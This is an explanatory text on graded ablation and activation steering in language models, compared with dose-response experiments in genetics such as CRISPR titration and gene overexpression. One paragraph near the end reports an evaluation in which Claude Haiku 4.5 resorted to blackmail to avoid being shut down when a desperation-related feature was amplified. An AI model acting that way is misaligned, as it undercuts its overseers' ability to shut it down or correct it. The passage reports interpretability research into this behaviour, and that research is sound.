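With a counterfactual baseline, removing a fraction α of a component moves it that fraction of the way to its value on the partner input. On the dose scale of Ahmad and colleagues, where 1 is the component's own value and −1 is its value on the partner input, the dose is then $1 - 2\alpha$. At α = 0.5 the component is midway between the two values, and beyond that it is closer to the partner's. Moving it halfway to the partner's value therefore removes as much of the contrast between the inputs as moving it all the way to the pair's midpoint.

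The baseline can also leave most of a component's work in place. Floro and Benedetto (2026), in *Cultural Binding Heads in Language Models*, studied questions such as which of two equally experienced presenters should speak about Feng Shui at a festival, with "either" as a third option. They measured how much more a model leaned towards naming a person, rather than answering "either", when one presenter belonged to the associated culture. Their baseline was the head's output on the same input after they blocked its attention from that person's identity to the cultural item, so the head could still pass on everything else.

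In each of eight models, full replacement (α = 1) at two or three heads weakened the effect by 9% to 23%. Intermediate values of α gave a graded response. The irregularities that Floro and Benedetto report occurred when they amplified the heads. The baseline keeps the rest of each head's output, so even full replacement removes only one of the things the head does.

Researchers can partially ablate a component by weakening all of its parts, or by removing some parts completely and leaving the others intact. Halving every part and deleting half of the parts may have different effects. *Spectral Tail Interventions in Decoder-Only Language Models* (2026) separates the two in weight matrices. A weight matrix is a sum of simple parts, each with a strength called its singular value. The experiment multiplies the strengths of a chosen set of parts by a number between 0 and 1, and varies the size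 of the set separately.

### Why geneticists study weak alleles

Deleting an essential gene kills the organism, which shows that the gene matters but reveals little about what it does. Banta, Enright and colleagues (2020) point out in *A High-Efficacy CRISPR Interference System for Gene Function Discovery in Zymomonas mobilis* that essential genes all have a fitness of zero at full knockdown but can differ widely at intermediate levels of knockdown. In an earlier example, the fly gene *mxc*, an overgrowth defect appeared only in larvae that kept some of the gene's function.

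Hypomorphs are therefore useful even when a null allele is available. An allelic series, a set of alleles of one gene that differ in how much function they keep, is even more useful. Geneticists can order the phenotypes by remaining function and see which defects appear first and whether they worsen gradually or suddenly. Domingo, Minaeva and colleagues (2025) note in *Nonlinear transcriptional responses to gradual modulation of transcription factor dosage* that such series are hard to assemble in people because the human population has too few variants that affect any given gene.

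Unlike an organism with a lethal gene knockout, an ablated network still produces output, but its performance can fall so low that further damage can't be detected. This probably affected Li and Subramani's test of addition circuits, where the circuits contained nearly all of the model's MLP blocks. Weakening the blocks slightly instead of removing them could keep accuracy high enough to show differences between baselines or tasks.

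### Guides that change gradually and genes that don't

Geneticists can now lower a gene's expression in steps without having to find a suitable set of mutants. In CRISPR interference, a short guide RNA directs the protein dCas9 to a chosen gene, where it blocks transcription without cutting the DNA. Mismatches between the guide and the gene weaken the block. Banta and colleagues used a set of mismatched guides to vary the amount of a fluorescent protein in the bacterium *Zymomonas mobilis* over a nearly hundredfold range.

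Mathis, Otto and Reynolds (2020), in *A simplified strategy for titrating gene expression reveals new relationships between genotype*, applied this method to *E. coli*. They began with 44 guides for four essential genes, adding mismatches one at a time from the end of the guide where they weaken binding least. For *dapB*, both the amount of RNA and the growth rate changed in small steps. For the other three genes, the amount of RNA stayed at about 10–20% of normal with few mismatches, then jumped to nearly normal somewhere between 10 and 12 mismatches.

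The experimenters controlled the number of mismatches, which was the nominal dose. The amount of RNA was closer to the effective dose. For those three genes, plotting growth against mismatches would have made it look as if the cells responded abruptly to gene loss, when it was the guides' effect on RNA that changed abruptly with the number of mismatches.

Mathis and colleagues then measured growth for 5,927 guides aimed at 88 genes. Some cells acquire mutations that disable the knockdown, which creates a second gap between nominal and effective dose. These cells grow normally and soon outnumber the rest. To correct for this, Mathis and colleagues put each guide into six separately labelled sets of cells and discarded sets that behaved unlike the others. Without this correction, the measured growth rate would have been significantly too high for about 5% of the guides.

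For 18 genes, even the guides without mismatches left growth above 75% of normal, although 12 of the 18 had been reported as essential. Mathis and colleagues confirmed that the guides reduced the RNA for five of those 12. Growth may suffer only when almost none of the gene product is left, cells may need the gene only to resume growth after a resting phase, or the original reports may have been wrong.

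The graded series also revealed effects that a single strong knockdown would have missed. Mathis and colleagues repeated the experiment with glycerol as food instead of glucose, and looked for genes whose knockdown had different effects in the two conditions. Fourteen of the differences they found (37%) showed up only in parts of the curve other than the minimum growth rate. The gene *holB*, which codes for part of the machinery that copies DNA, is essential on both foods, but at intermediate knockdown the cells grew much better on glycerol.

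This comparison assumes that a guide reduces expression equally on both foods. Mathis and colleagues inferred this from the growth data, where most genes behaved similarly and the known exceptions behaved as expected. If a guide for *holB* worked less well in glycerol, the *holB* curve would shift in the same way.

### Graded doses of a transcription factor

Domingo and colleagues avoided this problem by measuring the dose itself. In a line of human blood-cell precursors, they targeted three genes for transcription factors, proteins that control the expression of other genes. Some guides lowered the targeted gene's expression and others raised it. For every guide, they counted the RNA of the targeted gene and about 90 other genes in single cells.

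The dose of the gene *GFI1B* ranged from 0.28 to 1.42 times normal. Domingo and colleagues fitted a straight line and an S-shaped curve to each downstream gene's response, then compared the fits using a criterion that penalises the curve for its extra parameters. The curve was clearly better for 70.4% of the genes that responded to *GFI1B*. The shares were 40.7% for the transcription factor *NFE2* and 20.8% for *MYB*, but their narrower dose ranges probably explain part of the difference.

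A few genes, including *GATA2*, did not change in a consistent direction as the dose of *GFI1B* rose. Knocking out *GFI1B* could raise such a gene's expression even though a mild reduction lowers it. *TUBB1* expression fell quickly when *GFI1B* was reduced a little, then levelled off at about half its normal level. Two experiments that reduced *GFI1B* by different amounts, both past that point, would find no difference in *TUBB1* expression, which might suggest that *TUBB1* doesn't depend on *GFI1B*.

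The nonlinear responses remained when Domingo and colleagues considered only the range of doses that losing or gaining one copy of the gene would produce. They conclude that strong knockdowns and knockouts may differ from natural variation in kind as well as in size. However, they measured the cells eight days after introducing the guides, so their curves include any adjustment the cells had made by then, whereas a curve from a neural network contains only the responses within one forward pass.

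### The dose that later layers receive

Interpretability researchers know the scaling factor α exactly, but it is also a nominal dose, which can differ from the effective one. When they shrink one contribution to the residual stream, the next normalisation step scales up everything that is left, including what remains of the weakened component.

Suppose that the component's contribution has length $C$, that the rest of the stream has length $R$, and that the two are at right angles. If the researcher shrinks the component towards zero, the fraction of its original contribution that survives rescaling is

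$$E(\alpha) = (1-\alpha)\,\sqrt{\frac{R^2 + C^2}{R^2 + (1-\alpha)^2\, C^2}}$$

| Size of the contribution, $C/R$ | Effective dose at α = 0.5 | Effective dose at α = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 50% | 10% |
| 1 | 63% | 14% |
| 3 | 88% | 30% |
| 10 | 99% | 71% |

For a contribution as small as the one in the first row, the nominal and effective doses are nearly the same. When a researcher weakens many components together, the two doses can differ a lot. In the last row, the effective dose barely changes until the contribution is almost completely removed, much like the RNA of the three *E. coli* genes.

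Measurements so far suggest that rescaling has a modest effect. It explained only a small part of the backup heads' response in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, and Ahmad and colleagues attribute to it at most 4.5% of the changes they checked in later components. But they moved neurons towards their values on a partner input, which need not reduce the residual stream's norm. Scaling outputs towards zero could have a larger effect. A researcher can prevent this effect by recording the scale in the intact run and reusing it at every α.

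### A curve that stays flat until the end

Suppose that the output $Y$ of some process depends on the remaining effective dose $E$ of one of its parts:

$$Y = \frac{1.1\,E}{E + 0.1}$$

A full dose gives an output of 1. The output rises steeply at low doses and then levels off, as it would if the part were normally present in excess.

| Remaining dose $E$ | Output $Y$ | Lost since the previous row |
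|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 | – |
| 0.75 | 0.971 | 0.029 |
| 0.5 | 0.917 | 0.054 |
| 0.25 | 0.786 | 0.131 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.786 |

At half the dose, the process keeps 92% of its output. Removing the last quarter of the dose causes 79% of the total loss, about 27 times as much as removing the first quarter.

Geneticists call a gene haplosufficient if one working copy is enough for a normal phenotype. An animal with one normal copy and one null copy has about half the usual dose, which on this curve reduces output by 8%. That loss would be easy to miss, even though losing the second copy as well would eliminate the output. This is one reason many null mutations are recessive, meaning that they show only in homozygous animals.

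A gene is haploinsufficient if one working copy is not enough for normal function. If the 0.1 in the denominator becomes 1, and the 1.1 becomes 2 so that the full dose still gives 1, half the dose gives only 67% of the full output. Geneticists often classify transcription factors as haploinsufficient, which is one reason Domingo and colleagues studied them.

The two genes would look the same in a knockout. A half-dose experiment alone would also mislead, because the first gene would look nearly irrelevant.

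### Gradient scores as very small ablations

The gradient scores that researchers use to estimate ablation effects are like half-dose experiments with the dose reduced almost to zero. Let $F(\alpha)$ be the measure of behaviour when the component's output is $a_\alpha$. The gradient score $\hat{e}$ given earlier is the slope of $F$ at α = 0. It equals the full effect only if the slope stays the same from the original output to the baseline.

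In the saturation example, the slope at full dose is $0.11/1.1^2 = 0.091$. Based on a gradient score, we would therefore expect full removal to reduce the output by 9%, but it reduces it by 100%. Li and Janson reject gradients as a measure of importance for this reason. They add that averaging over many inputs does not help, because each gradient still describes only the effect of small changes from the model's normal state.

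Averaging along the path to the baseline does help, since the slopes add up to the total change:

$$F(1) - F(0) = \int_0^1 F'(\alpha)\,d\alpha$$

For the saturation curve, the average slope between full dose and none is

$$\int_0^1 \frac{0.11}{(E + 0.1)^2}\,dE = 0.11\left(\frac{1}{0.1} - \frac{1}{1.1}\right) = 1$$

which is the true loss. In practice, researchers evaluate the gradient at a limited number of points. Five evenly spaced points, each in the middle of its interval, give 0.80 for this curve, and ten give 0.93. The steep part near zero is narrow, and a coarse series can miss much of it.

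This method is called integrated gradients, the "IG" in EAP-IG. Even with many points, it can only estimate the effect of the ablation whose path it follows, so a more accurate estimate doesn't help if that effect is uninformative. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, a five-point version scored 0.581 at finding the backup heads, where 0.5 is chance, which was no better than ablating heads one at a time.

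The errors in plain gradient scores also follow a pattern, so they can be partly corrected. In *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) compared gradient estimates with the measured effects of replacing components' outputs with their values on a contrasting prompt. In an example with GPT-2, four components accounted for 80% of the total error. Many of the errors on a given prompt had the same sign. If the estimate for a component was wrong on one prompt, it also tended to be wrong in the same way on others, so the errors don't average out over more prompts.

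Zhang and colleagues used this regularity to measure some effects exactly and adjust the remaining estimates by the typical error. On single prompts, this lowered the average error in Gemma-2-9B by 17% to 26%, compared with using the same computing time to check the largest estimates. For average effects over many prompts of a factual recall task, corrections learned from earlier prompts cut the error by 75% to 79%.

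### Turning down the name movers

The saturation curve suggests that a component can look unimportant until almost all of it is gone. The three name movers in GPT-2 small behave differently. *Conditional Co-Ablation* multiplies their outputs by $1 - \alpha$, so the baseline is zero. For each $\alpha$, the table gives the logit difference on the IOI task, the size of the eight backup heads' outputs relative to normal, and the further drop in the logit difference from ablating a backup head.

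| α | Logit difference | Lost since the previous row | Size of backup outputs | Drop from ablating a backup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.583 | – | 1.000 | 0.047 |
| 0.25 | 2.502 | 0.081 | 1.038 | 0.062 |
| 0.5 | 2.441 | 0.061 | 1.077 | 0.076 |
| 0.75 | 2.398 | 0.043 | 1.114 | 0.090 |
| 1 | 2.357 | 0.041 | 1.150 | 0.104 |

The first quarter of the removal causes about twice as much loss as the last quarter. Removing half of the component causes 63% of the total loss, compared with 8% on the saturation curve. Extrapolating from the first quarter to full removal predicts a loss of 0.324, but the actual loss is 0.226. A gradient taken in the intact model would therefore probably overstate the effect of full removal here, whereas it badly understated it in the saturation example.

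The full ablation had already shown that the backups respond, but not whether they stay idle until the name movers fail or respond to any weakening. The graded series shows that they respond to any weakening, at least on average over prompts. The size of their outputs grew by nearly the same amount at every step, and so did the damage from ablating one of them. The outputs of random heads grew to only 1.006 times their normal size.

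The experiment does not show why the loss slows down. Both measures of the backups rise almost in a straight line, so stronger compensation near the end does not appear to be the reason. Other heads or the rescaling of the stream may contribute.

In another series, the researchers removed the name movers one after another, starting with the one whose removal had the largest effect. The backups' outputs grew to 1.031, 1.082 and 1.150 times normal. Each removal added more than the one before, although the series ends in the same state as the scaling experiment. The three heads differ from one another, so removing one head is not a fixed unit of dose, and this series alone does not show that backups respond more strongly as the failure gets worse.

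### Switches and straight lines

Ahmad and colleagues asked the same question about true-or-false judgements in four larger models. In each model, one or two neurons carried slightly more than half of the effect on the answer. The researchers moved these neurons' outputs in steps from their original values to the values they took on the partner statement. At each step, they measured how much other parts of the model contributed to the right answer. They tested single neurons and single directions, which are finer units than whole heads.

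If $\lambda$ is the remaining dose, their model for the contribution of a later part $r$ is a straight line:

$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r\,\lambda$$

Here $\text{own}_r$ is what the part contributes at a dose of 0, when the core neurons no longer distinguish the two statements. The slope $\gamma_r$ is negative if the part contributes more as the core neurons' signal weakens. Of 81 parts that the core neurons could influence, 68 had a slope clearly different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. Ahmad and colleagues had selected parts linked to words for truth and falsehood, so these proportions don't describe the models as a whole.

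They fitted the lines to measurements at doses of 1, 0 and −1, and used them to predict the contributions at 0.5 and −0.5. The typical error was 9% of the range over which a part's contribution varied. On the IOI task in GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads they could test also followed a line, all with negative slopes.

Ahmad and colleagues conclude that "self-repair" is a misleading name. In their account, the later parts of the network are always sensitive to the signal, and an ablation lowers that signal by a large and uncontrolled amount without switching anything on. The result of a single full ablation fits both this account and one with a switch. The results at intermediate doses favour the account without a switch, although Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that another smooth curve might fit as well as a line.

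### What a smooth curve can hide

These curves are averages over prompts, and an average can be smooth even if the response to every prompt is abrupt. If each prompt's logit difference drops suddenly at some value of α, and these values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average falls in a straight line.

Domingo and colleagues faced the same problem, since an intermediate average dose could have come from a mixture of cells, some with the gene fully on and others with it fully off. Among cells with the same guide, they compared those in which they detected RNA from the targeted gene with those in which they did not. Downstream expression changed similarly in both groups, which suggests that individual cells had an intermediate dose. Single-cell methods often miss RNA that is present, which weakens this evidence. The check is easier in a network because a researcher can plot the curve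 for each prompt separately.

A small α also does not guarantee that the network stays close to its normal states. The second toy component from earlier outputs −5 or 5, and its readout returns any value unchanged except those strictly between −2 and 2, for which it returns 20. If a researcher moves each output towards the other one, an intermediate value within that range does more damage than the full replacement.

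| α | Value when the original is 5 | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 2.5 | 6.25 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 425 |
| 0.75 | −2.5 | 56.25 |
| 1 | −5 | 100 |

The component naturally produces the values at both ends of the path, but not those in the middle. If the readout changed gradually instead of jumping to 20, the curve would be smooth, but its peak in the middle would be just as misleading.

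The comparison with genes fails here because the point halfway between two natural activations may be one that the network never reaches. Half the normal amount of a protein is often within the range that cells encounter, for example in animals with one null copy of the gene.

A researcher can test whether a curve reflects the loss of what the component computes by repeating the size-matched controls at each α. Shrinking the component's output towards its mean changes it by $-\alpha\,\delta(x)$, and the control instead adds a scrambled version of that vector. If the two curves have the same shape, that shape may reflect the later layers' sensitivity to disturbance at that point more than the component's role.

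## What happens when a component is turned up past its normal level or reversed?

The removal strength α in the formula for a graded ablation, $(1-\alpha)\,a(x) + \alpha\, b$, can also be negative or greater than 1. A negative α moves the output away from the baseline, and an α above 1 moves it past the baseline. If the baseline is zero, the formula multiplies the output by $1-\alpha$, so an α of −1 doubles the output, −9 makes it ten times as large, and 2 reverses its sign. If the baseline is the mean, the formula multiplies only the deviation $\delta(x)$ by $1-\alpha$ and leaves the average $\mu$ unchanged.

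The earlier toy components show how the effects depend on the readout. The first component outputs 9 or 11, and its readout jumps to 30 when the output is below 8. The second outputs −5 or 5, and its readout jumps to 20 when the output is between −2 and 2. The table gives the average squared error.

| α | First component, zero baseline | First component, mean baseline | Second component (its mean is zero) |
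|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 101 | 1 | 25 |
| 1 | 401 | 1 | 425 |
| 2 | 401 | 4 | 100 |

With a zero baseline, reversing the first component does exactly as much damage as removing it, because the readout returns 30 in both cases. Reversing the second does less than a quarter of the damage of removing it, because that component normally produces both −5 and 5.

With a counterfactual baseline, the reversal comes earlier. At α = 1 the output already carries the partner input's signal, and at α = 2 the contrast is three times its original size, with the opposite sign.

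### Scaling an output and adding a vector

Scaling can only strengthen what a component already outputs. An output of zero stays zero at any multiple. Steering does not have this limit, because it adds a fixed vector $v$ to the residual stream $h$:

$$h \leftarrow h + s\,v$$

Papers usually call the steering strength α, but we write it as $s$ to distinguish it from removal strength. A common choice for the steering vector $v$ is the difference between the average activations on texts with and without some concept. Steering adds the same vector on every input, so it shifts the average activation without changing the deviations from it, whereas scaling around the mean changes the deviations but not the average.

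Stoehr, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Activation Scaling for Steering and Interpreting Language Models*, compared the two methods on IOI and on questions about capital cities. They trained either a multiplier or a vector for each layer and token position, so that the intervention favoured the right answer and, with its sign reversed, the wrong one. A 19-token prompt in GPT-2 XL required 912 multipliers or 1,459,200 vector coordinates. The multipliers did about as well as the vectors at switching answers without disturbing other tokens, and they lost less of their effect on new prompts. They caution that a successful intervention does not prove a behaviour is located where they intervened, since interventions elsewhere may work equally well.

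Researchers can also set a feature's activation to a chosen value, which is called clamping. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, did this in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, which correctly names Austin as the capital of the state containing Dallas. When they suppressed the "Texas" features and activated "California" features, the model answered "Sacramento". They suppressed features by setting them to a negative multiple of their original value, which corresponds to an α above 1. Some swaps needed larger activations, particularly when the replacement was not a US state. Grant and colleagues point out that multiples in this work reach 15 (an α of −14) and that such activations may lie far outside the natural range.

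### How models respond to stronger steering

Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, tested steering in eleven language models with concepts such as joy and evil, at strengths of up to 200. The share of responses that expressed the concept mostly rose along an S-shaped curve. In some cases the text degenerated into punctuation instead.

Single tokens behaved differently. Most tokens related to the concept became more probable, peaked and then declined. A simplified model explains why:

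$$p_s(z) \propto p_0(z)\, e^{s\,M(z)}$$

Here $p_0(z)$ is the normal probability of token $z$, and $M(z)$ measures, on a logarithmic scale, how much more probable the token is in contexts with the concept than in contexts without it. At low strengths, many tokens with a high $M$ gain probability, but as the strength increases, the token with the highest $M$ takes nearly all of it.

To measure the cost to general ability, Taimeskhanov and colleagues computed the models' prediction loss on a million tokens of web text. The loss rose on both sides of $s = 0$ and then levelled off. In the simplified model, the increase near zero is

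$$\Delta\text{loss} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,V s^2$$

where $V$ is the average variance of $M$ over possible next tokens. Halving a small strength therefore cuts the cost to a quarter. The loss levels off at large strengths because later layers normalise their input, which limits what they can add. Eventually $s\,v$ outweighs everything else in the stream, and the output no longer depends on the prompt.

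Steering can improve a model's accuracy on a particular task. *Alleviating Hallucination in Reasoning Tasks with Training-Free Uncertainty-Guided Steering* (2026) steered Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct at strengths from 0 to 0.5. Accuracy on common-sense questions and on the GSM8K mathematics problems rose over a broad middle range, then began to fall at 0.5. Taimeskhanov and colleagues conclude that steering always harms general performance, but their proof assumes a model that has learned its training data perfectly.

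The useful range of steering strengths varies widely between models. *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* (2026) compares steering methods at the strengths earlier work recommended, which are 3 to 4 for Mistral-7B and 20 to 23 for Falcon-7B. Some methods made answers more truthful at moderate strengths. But for one of them, ODESteer, higher strengths greatly lowered a measure of general response quality in Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B.

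The effect of a given steering strength also depends on the layer. *CLaS-Bench* (2026) tests whether steering can make a model respond in a chosen language. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a strength of 1 was enough in the early layers, while a strength of 5 worked best around layer 20. Strong steering made the text much less coherent in early layers but not in late ones. A strength value is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the model, the layer and the length of the vector.

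In some sweeps, performance does not decline at high strengths. In *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* (2026), steering changed which tool a model chose. Eight instruction-tuned models with at least 4 billion parameters reached high accuracy at strengths between 0.5 and 1, and accuracy did not decline at the higher strengths tested. However, accuracy measured only whether the model chose the intended tool, so it could miss damage to other abilities.

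Average curves also hide differences between inputs. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) found in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* that steering had the intended effect on average with all seven prompt types they used, but often had the opposite effect on individual inputs.

A model can also counteract steering. According to *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, Llama-3.3-70B sometimes breaks off a steered answer, writes that something is wrong and returns to the original task while the steering continues. Unlike the self-repair described earlier, this recovery happens over many forward passes, as the model processes the text it has already written.

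### What overexpression shows

Geneticists overexpress a gene by making cells produce more of its product than usual, which can show that the gene is sufficient for an effect. The standard example is *MyoD*, which codes for a transcription factor in muscle. In *Comparison of endogenous and overexpressed MyoD*, Yao, Fong and colleagues (2013) used a virus to add the gene to mouse fibroblasts, a type of connective tissue cell, and the cells turned into muscle. Adding *MyoD* to fibroblasts is more like steering than scaling, because these cells do not normally make the protein.

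Overexpressing a gene can also have effects that reveal little about its normal role. Niu, Li and colleagues (2008), in *Mechanisms of Cell Cycle Control*, overexpressed genes in 5,556 yeast strains and found 108 that reproducibly delayed cell division when overexpressed. One of them, *SKO1*, helps cells respond to osmotic stress, but overexpressing it stopped division by activating the yeast mating pathway.

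Overexpression and deletion had different effects for 92–94% of the genes. Niu and colleagues take this as support for the idea that many genes gain functions when overexpressed. The difference alone does not prove this, because more of a gene's normal activity should also have a different effect from none, and other genes may mask the effect of a deletion.

Overexpressing a gene often does harm. In *A genome‐scale yeast library with inducible expression of individual genes*, 987 of 5,671 strains (17%) grew more slowly when the researchers increased the expression of one gene, and growth slowed further as expression rose. The harmful genes were no more likely than others to code for proteins that work together in a group, which counts against the explanation that too much of one protein upsets the balance within its group.

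An excess of a protein can even have effects similar to those of a shortage. *JiangShi(僵尸)* describes a fly gene whose normal protein, when overproduced, causes almost the same defects as mutations in the gene. A researcher who finds that amplifying and ablating a component have the same effect on a network therefore cannot conclude that the component has no influence in either direction.

### Hypermorphs and antimorphs

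A hypermorph is more active than the normal allele, so it resembles an amplified output. A researcher can multiply a neural network's activation by any number, but Domingo and colleagues could raise *MYB* expression in human cells to only 1.13 times normal. They also found that raising and lowering a gene's expression need not have equal and opposite effects. Other genes responded more strongly when *GFI1B* expression rose than when it fell, because the response to lower expression levelled off.

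An antimorph works against the normal gene, much as a component's reversed output can work against other components. In the IOI task, the three name mover heads in GPT-2 small directly contribute 2.52 to the logit difference. If everything else stayed the same, removing them would lower it by 2.52 and reversing them would lower it by 5.04, but in practice the backup heads would respond.

A reversed component is an imperfect match for an antimorph because multiplying its output by −1 also reverses the output's average, which later components may rely on. The damage may come from an unfamiliar signal rather than from opposition to the normal one, in which case the component is closer to a neomorph.

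### Why an effect at ten times the normal level may mislead

Making a component's output ten times as large can change a model's answer even if the component has hardly any influence at its normal level. For example, the component might contribute −0.1 to a logit difference of 0.8. At ten times its normal size, it would contribute −1, which would lower the logit difference to −0.1 and flip the answer. Removing it would only raise the logit difference to 0.9.

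The component may also have no effect at its normal level. Suppose that its output $a$ is never above 1 and that a later unit computes $\max(0, a - 5)$. The later unit outputs 0 whether the component is intact or missing, but it can output up to 5 if a researcher multiplies $a$ by ten. This is a hidden pathway, and Grant and colleagues warn that such pathways can make a mistaken hypothesis appear correct.

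*Evaluating feature steering* (Anthropic, 2024) varied the strength of 29 features in Claude 3 Sonnet from −20 to 20. Accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, held up fairly well between −5 and 5 and fell sharply outside that range. The study also found some effects outside a feature's usual context. Raising a feature linked to anti-abortion views from −5 to 5 increased the choice of anti-immigration answers by 21.6%, while a feature linked to immigration changed the same measure by only 3.9%.

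The anti-abortion feature did not appear to activate on text about immigration, so steering gave it an effect in a context where it is normally inactive. This happened at strengths that left general ability largely intact, so a useful steering strength can still be outside the feature's normal range.

Amplification can also make an important component look unimportant. On the saturation curve from the last section, $Y = 1.1E/(E + 0.1)$, ten times the normal dose raises the output by only 9%, although removing the component reduces the output to zero.

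### The reply from redundancy

Some components matter at their normal level even though removing them has no visible effect. According to *Biological Role and Clinical Implications of MYOD1L122R Mutation in Rhabdomyosarcoma*, for example, mice missing only *MyoD* or only the related gene *Myf5* develop normal muscle, but mice missing both have no skeletal muscle. In *MyoD* mutants, *Myf5* becomes more active and compensates for the loss.

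The single knockouts alone would not have revealed either gene's role, but overexpressing either one can turn fibroblasts into muscle. Niu and colleagues give this kind of redundancy as one reason for their overexpression screen. Backup heads can hide another head's role in the same way.

The evidence that muscle development normally depends on these genes comes from the double knockout, because the fibroblast experiment alone shows only what the protein can do in a cell that usually lacks it.

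### How to decide a particular case

If amplifying a component changes a network's behaviour but removing it does not, a researcher can adapt the double knockout by removing the component again while its suspected backups are ablated or held at their original outputs. A large additional loss would support the redundancy explanation. If there is still no loss, the component probably affects the behaviour only at abnormal strengths, unless the researcher has missed a backup.

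Testing several levels around the normal one also helps. If the behaviour changes steadily as the component's output is scaled from 0.8 to 1.2 times normal, the component matters in its usual range. If the behaviour starts to change only at five times the normal output, that suggests a new effect. A flat response near the normal level is harder to interpret, because backups or saturation could also produce it.

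Researchers can also test whether a strong intervention acts through the normal route. In the fibroblasts that Yao and colleagues turned into muscle, the level of MyoD protein was about four times that in normal muscle cells. The excess protein mostly bound more heavily to the usual DNA sites. At the same statistical threshold, they detected about twice as many binding sites as in normal muscle cells, but 93% of the 35,000 strongest sites were also among the 110,000 strongest in normal muscle cells. This supports using moderate overexpression to study MyoD, but it is weak evidence about a neural network feature at 15 times its normal activation.

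In a network, the equivalent is to check which later components respond and whether their activations stay within their natural ranges. The position at which an intervention works can provide further evidence. When Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote a rhyming couplet, Lindsey and colleagues found features for possible final words that were active only at the line break before the second line. Steering these features at that position changed the final word, but steering them at other positions did not. A general disturbance would be less likely to depend on position in this way, although some positions may be more sensitive to any change.

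A feature's connections can also help predict when inhibiting it will change a model's answer. Goel, Kauvar and Turner (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, studied two features related to green that were both active when a model answered a question about the colour of grass. Inhibiting one changed the answer to "Red", while inhibiting the other had no effect. The second feature was connected to later features for hexadecimal colour codes. When the researchers asked for the code for green, inhibiting this second feature changed the answer to the code for blue.

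Goel and colleagues then had a language model rank similar features by how likely they were to change an answer. Its score, where 0 is perfect and random ranking would average 0.5, improved from 0.446 to 0.355 when the descriptions included each feature's later connections. The improvement is modest and based on ten groups of features.

In a test where an AI assistant can use blackmail to avoid being shut down, Claude Haiku 4.5 normally refuses, but it resorted to blackmail when researchers amplified one of several features related to desperation. Ablating the feature in this test cannot show whether blackmail normally depends on it, because the unsteered model generally does not blackmail. Testing that dependence would require prompts on which the model resorts to blackmail without steering.

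## Which baseline answers which question?

Turning a component up or down still requires choosing a baseline, because the removal strength only sets how far its output moves towards or away from that baseline. Researchers have defended each of the usual baselines as the right one. They often disagree because they are asking different questions, but a baseline can also be poorly suited to the question it is used for.

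### The best the model could do without the component

Li and Janson explicitly ask how well the model could have done on a task without a given component. They call optimal ablation the unique answer because no other total ablation has a smaller loss gap.

Strictly, only the size of the gap is unique. Different constants can give the same loss but make the ablated model behave differently. In the second toy example, 2 and −2 were equally good constants, but the readout outputs 2 with one and −2 with the other.

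A more serious objection is that a constant fitted to the task can supply a useful default. The earlier classifier, which relied entirely on one component to choose between two answers, had a loss of $\ln 2$, about 0.69, without it. That is the best possible loss if both answers are equally common. If one answer, say "Mary", is right on 90% of the prompts, a constant that makes the model say "Mary" with probability 0.9 has a loss of

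$$-0.9 \ln 0.9 - 0.1 \ln 0.1 \approx 0.33$$

The component has the same function in both cases, but its measured importance falls by more than half. The lower value correctly answers Li and Janson's question for those prompts but is misleading for any others. Wang and colleagues drew names at random, which balances the answers and removes this particular default.

The other worry is that the search selects the constants that make the ablated model perform best. This matters little for one head, but testing the whole IOI circuit would mean replacing the other 118 heads of GPT-2 small. Each head can write in 64 independent directions, so fitting one constant per head means fitting 7,552 numbers. Li and Janson attribute the low loss of their circuits under optimal ablation to reduced spoofing, but the loss could also be low partly because the constants jointly do some of the task. Testing on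 new prompts would reveal constants overfitted to the original prompts, but not constants that encode a default valid for the whole task.

### Keeping the component's own state natural

The advantage of resampling and matched inputs is that the component takes only values it really produces. *Causal scrubbing*, a method from Redwood Research, relies on this. A researcher's explanation of a network implies that some activations could change without affecting the behaviour. The method works backwards from the output, replaces those activations with values as random as the explanation allows, and checks whether the behaviour persists.

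For example, suppose the explanation is that a name mover passes on only the identity of the indirect object. Replacing its output in the sentence about Mary and John with its output on "When Mary and Tom went to the park, Tom gave a book to" should then not lower the logit difference. If the logit difference falls, the head must have carried something else that matters, such as the giver's name. Resampling does not push the model towards a wrong answer here, because the two sentences have the same answer.

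Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, recommend patching from another prompt over zero and mean ablation in most situations, mainly because it lets the researcher choose which information to change. An activation in a run on "The Colosseum is in" may carry the language of the prompt, the landmark, and the fact that the sentence is about a location. Zeroing the activation removes all three. Patching from an Italian version of the prompt changes the language but keeps the landmark, while patching from "The Louvre is in" changes the landmark but keeps the language.

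The choice of partner therefore determines what the experiment can find. The table adapts some of their examples to the sentence about Mary and John.

| Names in the partner sentence | What the patch can trace |
|---|---|
| Alice and John; John gave | the identity of the indirect object |
| Mary and John; Mary gave | the identity and position of the indirect object |
| Mary and John; Alice gave | whether a name occurs twice at all |
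| Alice and Bob; Charlie gave | all components relevant to the task |

Heimersheim and Nanda suggest narrow changes for exploring what a component does, and wide ones for confirming that a proposed circuit is complete. They also warn that a result applies only to the kinds of prompt tested. For example, a component that detects when the answer should be a name will look irrelevant in all four rows, because every partner sentence also calls for a name.

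Li and Janson object that good prompt pairs are hard to find. The two prompts usually have to match token for token except at a few positions, which is feasible for IOI but may be impossible for a broad ability. Researchers also have to decide, for each task, which information the second prompt should leave out.

Activations from a prompt about another person can also do more than remove information. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) retested a circuit in Pythia-2.8B that recalls which of three sports a famous athlete plays. The original test had used mean ablation on the connections outside the circuit. When Miller and colleagues used resampling instead, accuracy fell to zero.

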